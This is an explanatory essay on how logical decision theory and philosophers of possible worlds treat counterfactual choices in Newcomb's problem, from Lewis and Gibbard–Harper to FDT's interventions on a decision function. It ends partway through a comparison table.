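# Counterfactuals as consistent worlds in logical decision theory

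## Newcomb's problem and the question of what the other choice would be

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Most theories in the field have the agent ask what would happen if it took each of its options, and then pick the option with the best outcome. The agent will take only one option, so its answers about the others are counterfactuals, which are claims about how things would be if something false were true. Counterfactuals about everyday choices are usually easy to judge. Someone who stayed in can say quite reliably that she would have got wet if she had gone out. They are harder to judge when the agent is a deterministic program and somebody has already worked out what it will choose, because the option it doesn't take may then describe something that could not happen. Logical decision theory, a family of theories that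 took shape from about 2009, deals with agents of this kind. One proposal within it is that every option should be a complete and consistent world, containing an agent that really takes the option and a history and predictor consistent with that choice.

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick made known in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Beforehand, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to one-box. The contents of the boxes are now fixed. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), such predictions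 have been right 99% of the time.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two established theories give opposite advice here. Both have the agent choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. (Dollars can stand in for value.) The theories differ over which probabilities to use.

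Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act whose performance would be the best news. What matters is how likely the opaque box is to be full given that the agent one-boxes, which is 0.99, or given that it two-boxes, which is 0.01:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the agent one-boxes, and by a wide margin. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first sum in their discussion of EDT. This is a slip, and they have $990,000 for the same sum a little later.)

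Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The agent's choice does not cause the opaque box to be full or empty, so CDT holds its contents fixed. Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing dominates because it yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty.

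Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an argument for two-boxing in which a friend has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent might as well take both boxes without looking at the signal. One-boxers answer that they are the ones who go home with a million. Two-boxers reply that people in business class are richer than people in economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich.

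The arithmetic depends on how we read the word "if", and one-boxers and two-boxers read it differently. Philosophers often analyse "if" sentences using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, each settling whether every statement is true or false. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) puts both camps' claims in these terms. A one-boxer thinks that if she had taken both boxes, the opaque one would have been empty, because in the closest world where she takes both, the predictor foresaw her choice. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty thinks it would still have been empty if she had taken only that box. The closest world where she does so is, for her, one where the predictor was wrong. They disagree about which world is closest, but both assume that the agent makes the other choice in some possible world.

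### The object of choice in FDT and UDT

Logical decision theorists redefine what the agent is choosing. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an unfinished online guide, summarizes the view with the slogan that agents should choose as if controlling the logical output of their decision algorithm.

In functional decision theory (FDT), the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results wherever anyone computes or predicts that function. In Newcomb's problem, this gives an expected payoff of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same figures as EDT, because the predictor has in effect computed the same function as the agent.

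Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, adds a second change. The agent chooses a policy, which is a function from each observation it might make to an action. It judges the policy as it would have before taking any observation into account.

Policies need something to carry them out, and for a program that is its source code. Two quite different pieces of code may carry out the same policy, but one piece of deterministic code cannot carry out two policies. In Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses, so its policy comes down to "one" or "two". (With transparent boxes it would have more to observe, and the difference between acts and policies would matter.)

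### The problem as a program

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, write A() for the agent and E() for its environment. In that notation, Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, one whose prediction always matches what the agent does, takes only a few lines:

```
def E():
    prediction = A()
    if prediction == "one":
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0

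    choice = A()
    if choice == "one":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

The predictor runs the agent's code and fills the box according to the result, which requires no special powers. Later the agent's code runs again to make the choice, and E pays out. A can be as long as one likes. It may contain the text of E and even its own text, and it may reason about both at length before it returns an answer. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a 1938 theorem of Kleene's that shows how to build programs that contain their own text.

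If A returns "one", the first call fills the box, the second call takes it, and E returns 1,000,000. If A is instead a program that returns "two", the first call leaves the box empty and E returns 1,000. The other two amounts in the payoff table, $0 and $1,001,000, cannot occur, because they would require the same code to return different results on its two runs.

Let A be a program that returns "one". Its output follows from its code as a sum follows from its terms. "A returns 'two'" is therefore mathematically false and holds in no possible world, even though other agents two-box in many possible worlds. Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that a decision function in their own theory could no more have given a different output on the same input than 6288 + 1048 could have equaled something other than 7336.

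To choose, A has to put some value on two-boxing, and classical logic doesn't help with that. In classical logic, an inconsistent description, meaning one that contains a contradiction, implies every statement. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. If we add "A returns 'two'" to the truth that A returns "one", it follows that E pays $1,000, but also that E pays a billion dollars and that 7 is 8.

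The meaning of "if" raises the same problem. Anna Salamon's post *Decision theory* (2009) borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, about a piece of butter that somebody ate yesterday and that nobody ever heated. Logic textbooks give "if" a reading on which any conditional with a false first half is true. On that reading, it is true both that the butter would have melted if someone had heated it to 150°F and that it would not have melted. We can avoid this for the butter by considering a possible world in which someone heats it, but there is no possible world in which A returns "two". Robert Stalnaker's account of conditionals uses the nearest possible world, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that it counts a conditional as true if its first half holds in no world. So "if A returned 'two', it would get $1,000" is true, as is the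 same sentence with a billion dollars, and an agent that ranked its options by such sentences could justify any choice.

What, then, does the two-boxing alternative describe when A compares its options? Soares and Fallenstein ask how to construct the alternative environment "in which a deterministic part of the environment does something it doesn't", and they say that no satisfactory theory of this exists.

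### Why a fallible predictor does not help

The difficulty remains when the predictor is imperfect, as in the 99% version of the problem. In the program, the line `prediction = A()` would be replaced by one that copies A's output 99 times in 100 and reverses it the rest of the time. E can now pay any of the four amounts in the table, depending on what A is and on chance. But only the predictor is random. A is the same program as before and returns "one" on every run, even when the prediction is wrong. An imperfect predictor therefore makes it possible for the prediction to differ from the choice, but it is still impossible for A to two-box.

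The conflict between the theories hardly depends on the predictor's accuracy. With these payoffs, an EDT agent one-boxes as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, while a CDT agent two-boxes regardless. Soares and Fallenstein call it a common misconception that such problems need a perfect predictor, and give the example of an agent playing against its own programmers, who can foresee its move with 90% accuracy. Howard Sobel, who defended two-boxing, argued that even a prediction certain to be accurate leaves the character of the problem unchanged, and the same view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) gives a game-theoretic argument that the paradox stays the same even if the "prediction" comes after the choice.

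If an agent tosses a coin to choose, however, there are consistent worlds for heads and for tails. A still has to decide whether to toss the coin, and that decision is as fixed as any other. The original version of the problem also ruled out this approach, since according to Arbital, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if she expects the agent to toss a coin.

### Three readings of "if A returned 'two'"

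The most literal reading is that this same program, with its code unchanged, gives a different output. This is what an FDT agent supposes. Conveniently, the prediction then changes too, because both lines of E that call A call the same program, so two-boxing is worth $1,000. The difficulty is that this requires a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is logically or mathematically impossible. If one fact of arithmetic changes, it is unclear which others should change with it, such as the output of an unrelated program that happens to agree with A, or of one written to do the opposite. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of a satisfactory account of this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they regard the problem as technical. They observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although that supposition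 may well be a contradiction. The comparison is limited because nobody yet knows whether the conjecture is true, and it is much less clear how anyone would reason from a supposition already known to be false, such as that 6288 + 1048 is 7337.

They also answer the question of what the alternative describes more directly, by saying that it need not describe a world. They think of an agent's hypotheticals as something like notes on scratch paper, used to work out a decision and then thrown away. That seems a fair account of what goes on in the agent, but it doesn't settle what the notes should contain. The agent's choice depends on whether it writes "box empty" or "box full" next to "two".

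Another reading replaces A with a different program, B, which returns "two". A world containing B is possible, so there is no threat of explosion, but the payoff depends on where B replaces A. If B replaces A in both lines of E, the predictor examines B, leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If B replaces A only in the line that makes the choice, the predictor has examined a program that one-boxes, and E pays $1,001,000. Both worlds are consistent, but the first favours one-boxing and the second favours two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a variant of FDT in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They argue that the predictor predicts the agent's actual function, so to make the prediction match the choice, the agent would have to imagine predictors treating its actual function as if it behaved like the substitute. That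 brings back the impossible supposition. Their argument is strongest when the predictor's copy of A is a fixed part of the set-up. If she instead examines whichever agent she meets, then in a world that has contained B from the start she examines B, and no fact of arithmetic has to change. Salamon describes a physical version of this reading, which varies the agent's "innards", the circuitry between its senses and its actions. Changing the circuitry also changes the forecast of a predictor who has scanned it, but it doesn't change a second agent who runs the same algorithm and has never scanned anyone.

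On the remaining reading, the alternatives reflect the agent's own ignorance. While A is deliberating, it does not yet know whether it will return "one" or "two". Soares and Fallenstein note that a reasoner can know the laws of logic and a program's source code without knowing the program's output. A can assign a probability to each output and ask what else would be likely in either case. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) emphasizes this kind of ignorance. It separates the system that holds an agent's beliefs from the system that makes its decisions, and recasts Newcomb's problem as one in which an outside observer can predict the decision better than the agent can from its own beliefs.

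This reading suits EDT, but it also has EDT's familiar problems. The probability of a full box given two-boxing is the probability of both together divided by the probability of two-boxing. Once A is certain that it will one-box, the divisor is zero and the conditional probability is undefined. Near-certainty can be worse. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent must choose between $1 and $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse its choice, in which case it will need a $1,000 check-up. If the agent is nearly sure that it will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray has struck, so it expects that option to leave it $900 down and takes the $1. The agent meant to ask what would happen if it chose the $100, but it evaluated a world where something has gone wrong with it.

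It is also unclear whose ignorance the alternatives depend on. An onlooker who has already run A knows that it returns "one", but can still sensibly ask whether A chose well. A program whose only instruction is to return "one" never deliberates, so it has no ignorance for the alternatives to depend on. Soares and Fallenstein discuss constant programs like this and wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if one of them chose differently, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would also count as an agent.

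## Miracles, changed pasts and Newcomb's problem: philosophers' possible worlds since the 1970s

The problem is easier for a human being than for the program A. Someone who one-boxes could have two-boxed without any change to the facts of arithmetic, so there are possible worlds in which she two-boxes. But the box is full in some of these worlds and empty in others, and philosophers were arguing about which of them matters long before anyone posed the problem for programs.

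The usual account of counterfactuals comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who developed it in the late 1960s and early 1970s. To judge whether Q would be true if P were, we go to the world most similar to ours in which P is true and check whether Q is true there. (Stalnaker assumed a single closest world, while Lewis allowed ties.)

Which worlds count as similar depends on what we hold fixed. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, borrows an example from Frank Jackson about someone at a tenth-floor window with concrete below. "If I had jumped, I would have been killed" seems true. But the speaker wants to live, so "if I had jumped, it would have been because someone had put up a safety net" also seems true. No single reading makes both true. The first sentence is true if we hold the bare concrete fixed, and the second if we hold the wish to live fixed and let the past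 differ in a way that leads up to the jump. Philosophers call this second way of evaluating a counterfactual backtracking.

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis ranked the criteria for how similar a possible world is to ours in ordinary contexts, where we don't backtrack. The most important is avoiding large, widespread violations of our laws of nature. The second is maximizing the region in which everything matches our world exactly, and the third is avoiding small, local violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing.

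Suppose determinism is true, so that the past and the laws together settle everything that happens. On Lewis's ordering, the closest world in which I act differently shares our past exactly until shortly before the act. Then a small event that our laws forbid, perhaps a few neurons firing, leads me to act differently. Lewis called this a small miracle. The world contains no contradiction, because the event breaks our laws but not the laws of that world. Lewis counts this world as closer than one that always obeys our laws, because the latter would have to differ from ours throughout its past. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, points out that Lewis accepts some backtracking, but only into the very recent past.

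### Gibbard and Harper's case for two-boxing

Allan Gibbard and William Harper built a version of CDT on such counterfactuals in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). In Gallow's notation, x > o means that outcome o would come about if the agent did x, and D(o) is how desirable o is. The utility of an option is then

U(x) = Σ Pr(x > o) × D(o)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Where an EDT agent would use Pr(o | x), Gibbard and Harper use the probability that a counterfactual is true.

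If someone one-boxes and finds the million, then in the closest world where she two-boxes, the predictor has examined the same person, made the same prediction and filled the box before the small miracle changes her choice. She therefore leaves with $1,001,000. If she actually two-boxes and finds the box empty, it is also empty in the closest world where she one-boxes. Two-boxing thus comes out $1,000 ahead whatever probability she gives to a full box. Chris Leong, who writes on the online forum LessWrong, later used the term "decision counterfactual" for a model of this kind, in which only the choice changes and the past stays the same.

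The predictor is wrong in each of these alternative worlds. Gibbard and Harper accept this even for a predictor who never errs. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) quote their statement that the argument for two-boxing applies unchanged in that case. Harold Noonan explains the consequence in *Two-boxing is irrational*. Before choosing, an agent may say "if I were to one-box, the predictor would have foreseen it" and "if I were to two-box, the predictor would have foreseen it". On Gibbard and Harper's reading, the statement about the option the agent won't take is false, even though the predictor is always right.

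This is doubtful as an account of English. Noonan cites Kent Bach's example of a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, and who went to bed at midnight and got up at 8. It seems true that if he had got up at 6, he would have gone to bed at 10. Noonan still allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate what their conditionals mean, so the question becomes whether conditionals with that meaning should guide a choice.

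### Horgan's reply

Terence Horgan argued in 1981 that one-boxers can use the same semantics. The closest-world account leaves open how much weight each kind of similarity should have, so we can choose to preserve the predictor's success. The nearest two-boxing world is then one in which she foresaw two-boxing and left the opaque box empty. The agent would get $1,000 by two-boxing and $1,000,000 by one-boxing, so one-boxing is now the better choice under the same rule that favoured two-boxing.

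Horgan's world differs from ours in the prediction and in whatever led the predictor to make it, so the differences begin before she fills the box. Its history could diverge from ours through a small violation of our laws (a "miracle") before the prediction, or the world could obey our laws and differ from ours from the start. The predictor can be right in either case, because that requires only that the prediction match the choice.

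Both sides can therefore describe a consistent world, and the semantics does not decide between them. Two-boxers can cite causation as their reason for holding the contents of the box fixed, but one-boxers need a reason for holding the predictor's accuracy fixed. Viger and colleagues offer one. They agree that a player should two-box if the predictor's record is luck, because nothing then supports the claim that the predictor would have been right about a different choice. If the record is no accident, they argue, the predictor must be detecting a causal process that runs from the player's state of mind at her interview to her final decision. A rational person's beliefs and intentions cohere over time, so a player who would choose differently now would also have been different at the interview.

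They compare a decision to a golf swing. The ball has left the club before the follow-through begins, but a golfer who plans to stop her swing at impact will hit bad shots, because the two halves belong to one movement. The analogy works well as advice to someone who has yet to meet the predictor, but it is weaker at the moment of choice. If a golfer happened to stop right after a perfect strike, the ball would still fly perfectly, and a two-boxer will say that this is exactly the case she is asking about.

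### Noonan's argument about aims

Noonan grants Gibbard and Harper's counterfactuals but objects to how they use them. He asks what a person could be aiming for in two-boxing once she has decided to two-box and so expects to. She can't be aiming for the most money, because she has believed all along that one-boxers get more. She can't be aiming for at least $1,000 either, since she thinks one-boxing would very probably achieve that too. The only aim left is to get more than she *would* get if she one-boxed.

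Noonan doesn't think aims of this form are always empty. He imagines a businessman who cares only about doing better than his rival would in his place. The businessman can make $900,000 easily, $2 million through honest effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and he believes his rival would make $1 million. Wanting to beat his rival therefore gives him the ordinary aim of making more than $1 million. That aim rules out the easy option but gives him no reason to prefer $3 million to $2 million. Noonan's principle is that a counterfactual aim can justify an action only by generating an aim that we can state without a counterfactual.

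When the two-boxer applies the same procedure, she starts from her belief that the opaque box is empty and that she would therefore get $0 by one-boxing. Her resulting ordinary aim is to get more than nothing. But according to Noonan, she can't deny that she will get more than nothing if she one-boxes, since everything she knows about the predictor indicates that she will then get a million dollars. Her aim therefore supports one-boxing as well as two-boxing. A committed one-boxer does have an aim that distinguishes the two choices, which is to get a million dollars.

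The delicate step is the claim about what the two-boxer can't deny. Noonan says that once she is certain she will two-box, the probability of a million given one-boxing becomes undefined rather than lower. She therefore can't cite a low probability, but Noonan can't cite a high one either. If she is only nearly certain, the probability is still defined and high, and the argument is stronger. She can still reject the principle itself and say that she wants to do better than she otherwise would, even if she can't describe this in other terms. Lewis came close to saying this in 1981, when he wrote that ordinary conditionals persuade one-boxers and counterfactuals persuade two-boxers.

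### A bet on what the past determines

Newcomb's predictor can be wrong in some possible world even if she is never wrong in ours. The philosopher Arif Ahmed rules out this possibility in *Causal Decision Theory is false* by replacing her with the past itself. An agent, Suzie, must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 is $1 at odds of 10 to 1, and Bet 2 is $10 at odds of 1 to 10. Suzie believes that she is free to take either bet, and that at every past time there was already a cause that determined which one she takes.

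| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie takes Bet 1 | $10 (no law-abiding world) | −$1 |
| Suzie takes Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 (no law-abiding world) |

If Suzie takes Bet 1, the past caused her to take Bet 1, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. The other two cells require the past to have determined one choice while she makes the other. But a causal decision theorist would hold P fixed, because P is about yesterday and nothing Suzie does now affects yesterday. With P fixed, Bet 1 is better in both columns, so she takes the bet that is certain to lose. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* describes the general worry as CDT advising people to bet on the impossible, and traces it to Teddy Seidenfeld in 1984.

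The post *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, traces the problem to what causal decision theorists hold fixed, which is everything outside the agent's control, including the distant past and the laws of nature. If determinism is true, those facts together logically imply the agent's choice, so the theorist can't consistently hold them fixed while considering other choices.

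Schwarz is not persuaded by Ahmed's example. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* (2021), he discusses a version with raised and lowered hands, and he objects that the proposition P may be within the agent's control. P implies that Suzie will take Bet 2. If she can decide whether to take Bet 2, she seems to have some control over whether P is true, and then she has no reason to hold P fixed.

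Bets on the laws are harder to dismiss. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022), Adam Elga imagines someone who is confident of a deterministic theory, cares only about speaking the truth, and has to say whether the theory is true. Surely she should say yes. A causal decision theorist also wants her to two-box in Newcomb's problem. Elga notes that Ahmed had shown that many existing decision theories cannot give both answers. Elga extends the challenge to any method of supposing that one acts differently.

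### Keeping the laws and changing the remote past

Dorr illustrates the conflict with a blink. If you had blinked once more than you did while reading the last sentence, it seems that the distant past would have been the same, that the laws of nature would still have held, and that whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true. Given determinism, the distant past and the laws together imply that you didn't blink the extra time. So if you had blinked the extra time, you wouldn't have blinked it. By the same reasoning, every other actual truth would still have been true.

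Dorr thinks we understand counterfactuals too well to accept this result and say that they break down in a deterministic world. For example, given a full enough description of a deterministic world of dominoes, we can say which ones would ring a bell if they fell. We could instead give up the assumption about what follows, but Dorr finds it secure in the form the argument needs, which covers only possible suppositions, such as an extra blink, and a finite number of premises. He admits that it looks dubious for impossible suppositions. It seems to imply that if I were a poached egg, everything would be true, and some philosophers bring in impossible worlds to avoid saying so.

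That leaves the laws and the past, and Dorr lets the past differ. On his view, no law fails in the closest world where you blink, but history differs from ours all the way back to the initial conditions of the universe. Gallow describes the pasts of such worlds as differing from ours ever so slightly, at the microphysical level.

A changed past need not support Horgan's view. Tiny differences in the early universe could leave visible history unchanged until just before the choice. The predictor would then have made the same prediction and filled the opaque box, and the agent would two-box for $1,001,000, as on Lewis's account. But if the laws guarantee that the predictor's method succeeds, no law-abiding world contains her method, a prediction of one-boxing and an act of two-boxing together. If the closest world where the agent two-boxes still contains the predictor and her method, the opaque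 box there is empty, and Gibbard and Harper's own formula favours one-boxing.

Dorr's counterfactuals also handle Suzie's choice well. If she had taken Bet 1, the past would have been different, P would have been false, and she would have lost $1. But Gallow adapts Ahmed's examples into a pair of bets that causes trouble first for Lewis and then for Dorr. In each case you are certain that the world is deterministic and no miracles occur.

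In *Betting on a miracle*, bet a pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet b pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. Obviously you should take bet a. But on Lewis's account, if you take a and win $10, there would have been a miracle if you had taken b, and you would have won $11. If you take b and win $1, there would have been a miracle if you had taken a, and you would have won nothing. So on his account b has the higher utility whichever bet you take.

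*Betting on the past* has the same payoffs, but they depend on whether the universe began in a particular state c, and you are certain that it did. Dorr's account now favours b, because the initial conditions would have been different if you had chosen differently. Dorr responds that such situations are too outlandish for our judgements about them to carry much weight. He also observes that the problem goes away if the bet is described as being on the initial conditions being "what they actually are", because b then cannot pay more than $1 in any world.

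### Gallow's attempt to keep both

Gallow wants to say that if you had chosen differently, no law would have failed, *and* that the initial conditions would have been the same. To do this he denies that we may combine the two. He evaluates counterfactuals with causal models, which are sets of variables together with equations that state how some depend on others. For *Betting on a miracle*, let A be 1 if you take bet a and 0 if you take b, let M be 1 if there is a miracle and 0 if not, and let W be your winnings in dollars:

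W := 10 × A × (1 − M) + 11 × (1 − A) × M + (1 − A) × (1 − M)

In fact you take bet a and there is no miracle, so W is 10. To find out what would have happened if you had taken b, we set A to 0 and hold fixed everything that A does not influence. M stays at 0, so you would have won $1. Bet a is better, which is the right answer. A parallel model with a variable C for the initial conditions also gives the right answer in *Betting on the past*.

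M stays at 0 even if the closest worlds where you take b contain miracles, because Gallow requires causal influence to hold across a range of nearby worlds, including worlds other than ours in which you make the choice you actually make. If Lewis is right about closeness, those worlds contain miracles too, though ours does not. Some nearby worlds where you take bet a then contain a miracle and others don't, so your choice doesn't determine whether there is one. If Dorr is right, no nearby world contains a miracle, so your choice again makes no difference.

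No single model can include A, M and C together, because the equations of a proper model must allow every combination of values, and the absence of miracles and the actual initial conditions together imply that you take bet a. Gallow's alternative is therefore not a possible world. Each of his two conditionals is true on its own model, but no world makes both of their consequences true along with a different choice.

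Schwarz gives eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023). One concerns the range of nearby worlds. If closeness means similarity, our world must be closer to itself than any world with a miracle is, and Gallow loses his reason for holding M fixed. Gallow's paper treats closeness as a technical device, which he is free to define differently, but Schwarz is then unsure what it measures.

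In another objection, you decline a bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. Gallow's model implies that you would have won if you had bet, which sounds right. Schwarz then adds that whoever tosses the coin does so gently with the left hand if you bet and vigorously with the right if you don't. The simple model still implies that you would have won, though this is now far from clear. Gallow replied in the comments that the bet now influences the toss, so a larger model shows the simple one to be incorrect. He conceded that this calls for a more general treatment of indeterministic influence.

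Two further objections bear on whether we can do without a world. Suppose the laws contain a parameter that could be 0 or 1 and is in fact 1, and use a variable only for whether the laws have this general form. With the parameter at 0, the same initial conditions would have led to a history in which some past event never happened and you bet that it never happened. Form, initial conditions and bet can now vary independently, so Gallow's rules permit a model that contains all three. It implies that if you had bet against the event, the event would not have occurred. And consider a deal that pays $1 if there is no miracle and costs $1 if there is one, together with a similar deal about the initial conditions. Gallow recommends both. Schwarz asks why a single deal that combines them should be one on which the theory is silent. (The payoffs he gives, $2, $1 and $0, don't actually equal the sum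 of the two deals, which would be $2, $0 and −$2. The difficulty is the same with the correct figures.)

Boris Kment's *Decision, causality, and predetermination* still requires a possible world. Kment has the agent evaluate an option at possible worlds that match ours in everything her decision doesn't affect, assuming that the option is compatible with those facts. This rule handles Suzie's case. If Bet 1 is compatible with yesterday's state and the laws, then yesterday's state did not determine Bet 2, so P is false and Bet 1 loses $1. Bet 2 wins $1 on the corresponding assumption. Kment regards Newcomb cases as evidence for CDT and Ahmed's cases as evidence for EDT, and he offers his rule as a way to get both right.

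### Backtracking in causal models

Causal models are usually used for counterfactuals that don't backtrack. Judea Pearl's standard method makes a supposition true by an intervention, which deletes the equation for a variable and sets its value directly. The variable's causes keep their actual values. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gave the first general method for backtracking within the same framework. It keeps every equation and changes the background variables, which stand for factors that the model doesn't explain.

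In their example, X is a background value U_X, Y is X + U_Y, and Z is X + Y + U_Z. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background values must be 1, 1 and −1. We then ask what Z would have been if Y had been 3. An intervention leaves X at 1 and gives Z = 3. If we backtrack, we can make X + U_Y equal 3 in many ways. Raising only U_Y gives Z = 3, raising only U_X gives Z = 4, and raising both equally gives Z = 3.5. To choose among these, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution over alternative backgrounds given the actual one, which usually favours small changes. With bell-shaped distributions, the expected value of Z is 3 + r/(1 + r), where r measures how readily U_X changes compared with U_Y.

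The same freedom arises with a fallible predictor. Suppose she scans the agent's disposition, and the choice depends on both that disposition and what happens to the agent after the scan. If the disposition is easier to change, the box is empty in the two-boxing world. If what happens after the scan is easier to change, the box is full, which gives Gibbard and Harper's payoffs without breaking any law. Backtracking alone therefore doesn't guarantee one-boxing, though it does when the predictor is perfect and nothing after the scan can affect the choice.

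*Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) doesn't discuss Newcomb's problem, but it gives an example that fits the perfect case. A stop signal S controls two production lines, so that A = S and B = S, and both lines have stopped. If line A had kept running, would line B have kept running too? Intervening on A leaves the signal on, so B still stops, whereas backtracking turns the signal off, so B runs. If S is the agent's disposition, A the choice and B the prediction, the first answer is the two-boxer's and the second is the one-boxer's. Liu and colleagues regard both as correct, the first for a question about outside manipulation and the second for a question about a different history under the same mechanisms. Their own contribution is a method for cases where the observed facts fit several backgrounds. It starts from a probability distribution over these backgrounds and shifts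 it by the smallest total distance that makes the supposition true. They describe this preference for small shifts as a modelling choice that preserving the mechanisms does not require.

Two-boxers can object that backtracking discards the information they care about. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that it cannot distinguish a model in which X causes Y from one in which Y causes X, or from one in which both have a common cause, provided the models give the variables the same values for every background. Backtracking would then not distinguish a prediction that my choice causes from one that merely shares a cause with my choice. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes a related problem with a standard example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. If the closest world where Billy doesn't throw is one where Suzy doesn't throw either, the bottle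 survives in that world, and Billy's throw counts as a cause of the breakage. The same work shows that we can move gradually between full backtracking and none by choosing which variables to hold fixed.

An agent in a deterministic world one-boxes and finds the million. The table shows how each of these accounts fills in the alternative in which she two-boxes.

| Account | What differs, and from when | Does it break a law? | Opaque box |
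|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, Gibbard and Harper | A small event just before the choice | Yes | Full |
| Horgan | The prediction and what led to it | It may or may not | Empty |
| Dorr | Microscopic details, from the beginning | No | Full, unless the laws guarantee the predictor's success |
| Gallow | The choice and its effects (no single world) | No | Full |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Background variables, such as the agent's disposition | No | Empty, unless the change comes after the scan |

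None of these provides a world in which program A returns "two". A small miracle can make the computer running A display "two", but then the computer has failed to run A correctly. A different early universe can lead a programmer to write a two-boxing program, but that program is not A. Dorr's reasoning relied on an extra blink being possible, whereas the same code cannot return a different output.

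The difficulty is easy to see in causal models. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that if one equation sets Y equal to X, no change of background will make X and Y differ, so supposing that they do has no solution. Likewise, if A's code is a fixed mechanism that returns "one" whatever the background, "A returns 'two'" has no solution. Moving the code into the background, where it can vary, gives a solution but brings back the world in which another program has replaced A from the start. Whether A itself chooses differently there depends on whether A is identical to its code.

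## Supposing that a fixed program gives another output, 2010–2017

No possible world contains the program A returning "two", so to weigh that option, A has to reason from an impossible supposition. Between 2010 and 2017, logical decision theorists worked on two ways of doing this without concluding that two-boxing pays a billion dollars. One uses a diagram of what depends on A's output. The other has A search for formal proofs about what each output would lead to.

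### What depends on a function

Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both display 7336, though neither display affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the calculators on opposite sides of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently. Someone who reads one display can still work out what the other shows, because both calculators compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two such systems *subjunctively depends* on that function.

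On their account, ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, since she would have written something else if it had displayed something else. A coincidence doesn't create subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

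In Newcomb's problem, the choice and the prediction both subjunctively depend on the agent's decision function. To work out what would happen if it two-boxed, an FDT agent imagines changing the function's output and everything that subjunctively depends on that output, while holding everything else fixed.

### Intervening on the function

Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into a procedure by using Pearl's interventions on a graph, in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs to it from each variable it directly depends on. The intervention do(X = x) cuts the arrows into X, sets X to x, and recalculates whatever lies downstream. With V for the value of the outcome, the rules are:

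- CDT: choose the a with the highest expected V given do(Act = a)
- FDT: choose the a with the highest expected V given do(F = a)

Here F is the output of the agent's decision function on its present beliefs and observations. The agent's model therefore has a node for the result of the calculation the agent is carrying out. The agent needs only a name for that result, not its value, so this isn't a vicious circle.

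In CDT's graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to its act and to the prediction, from the prediction to the opaque box, and from the act and the box to the payoff. Intervening on the act cuts it off from the predisposition, so the prediction and the box don't change. In FDT's graph, F replaces the predisposition. Setting F to "two" makes the agent two-box, and it also changes the prediction to "two", except in the 1% of cases where the predictor errs.

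Suppose the agent is confident that it will one-box, and is therefore 99% sure that the opaque box is full.

| | Intervening on the act | Intervening on the function |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a full box if it one-boxes | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance of a full box if it two-boxes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Expected payoff of one-boxing | $990,000 | $990,000 |
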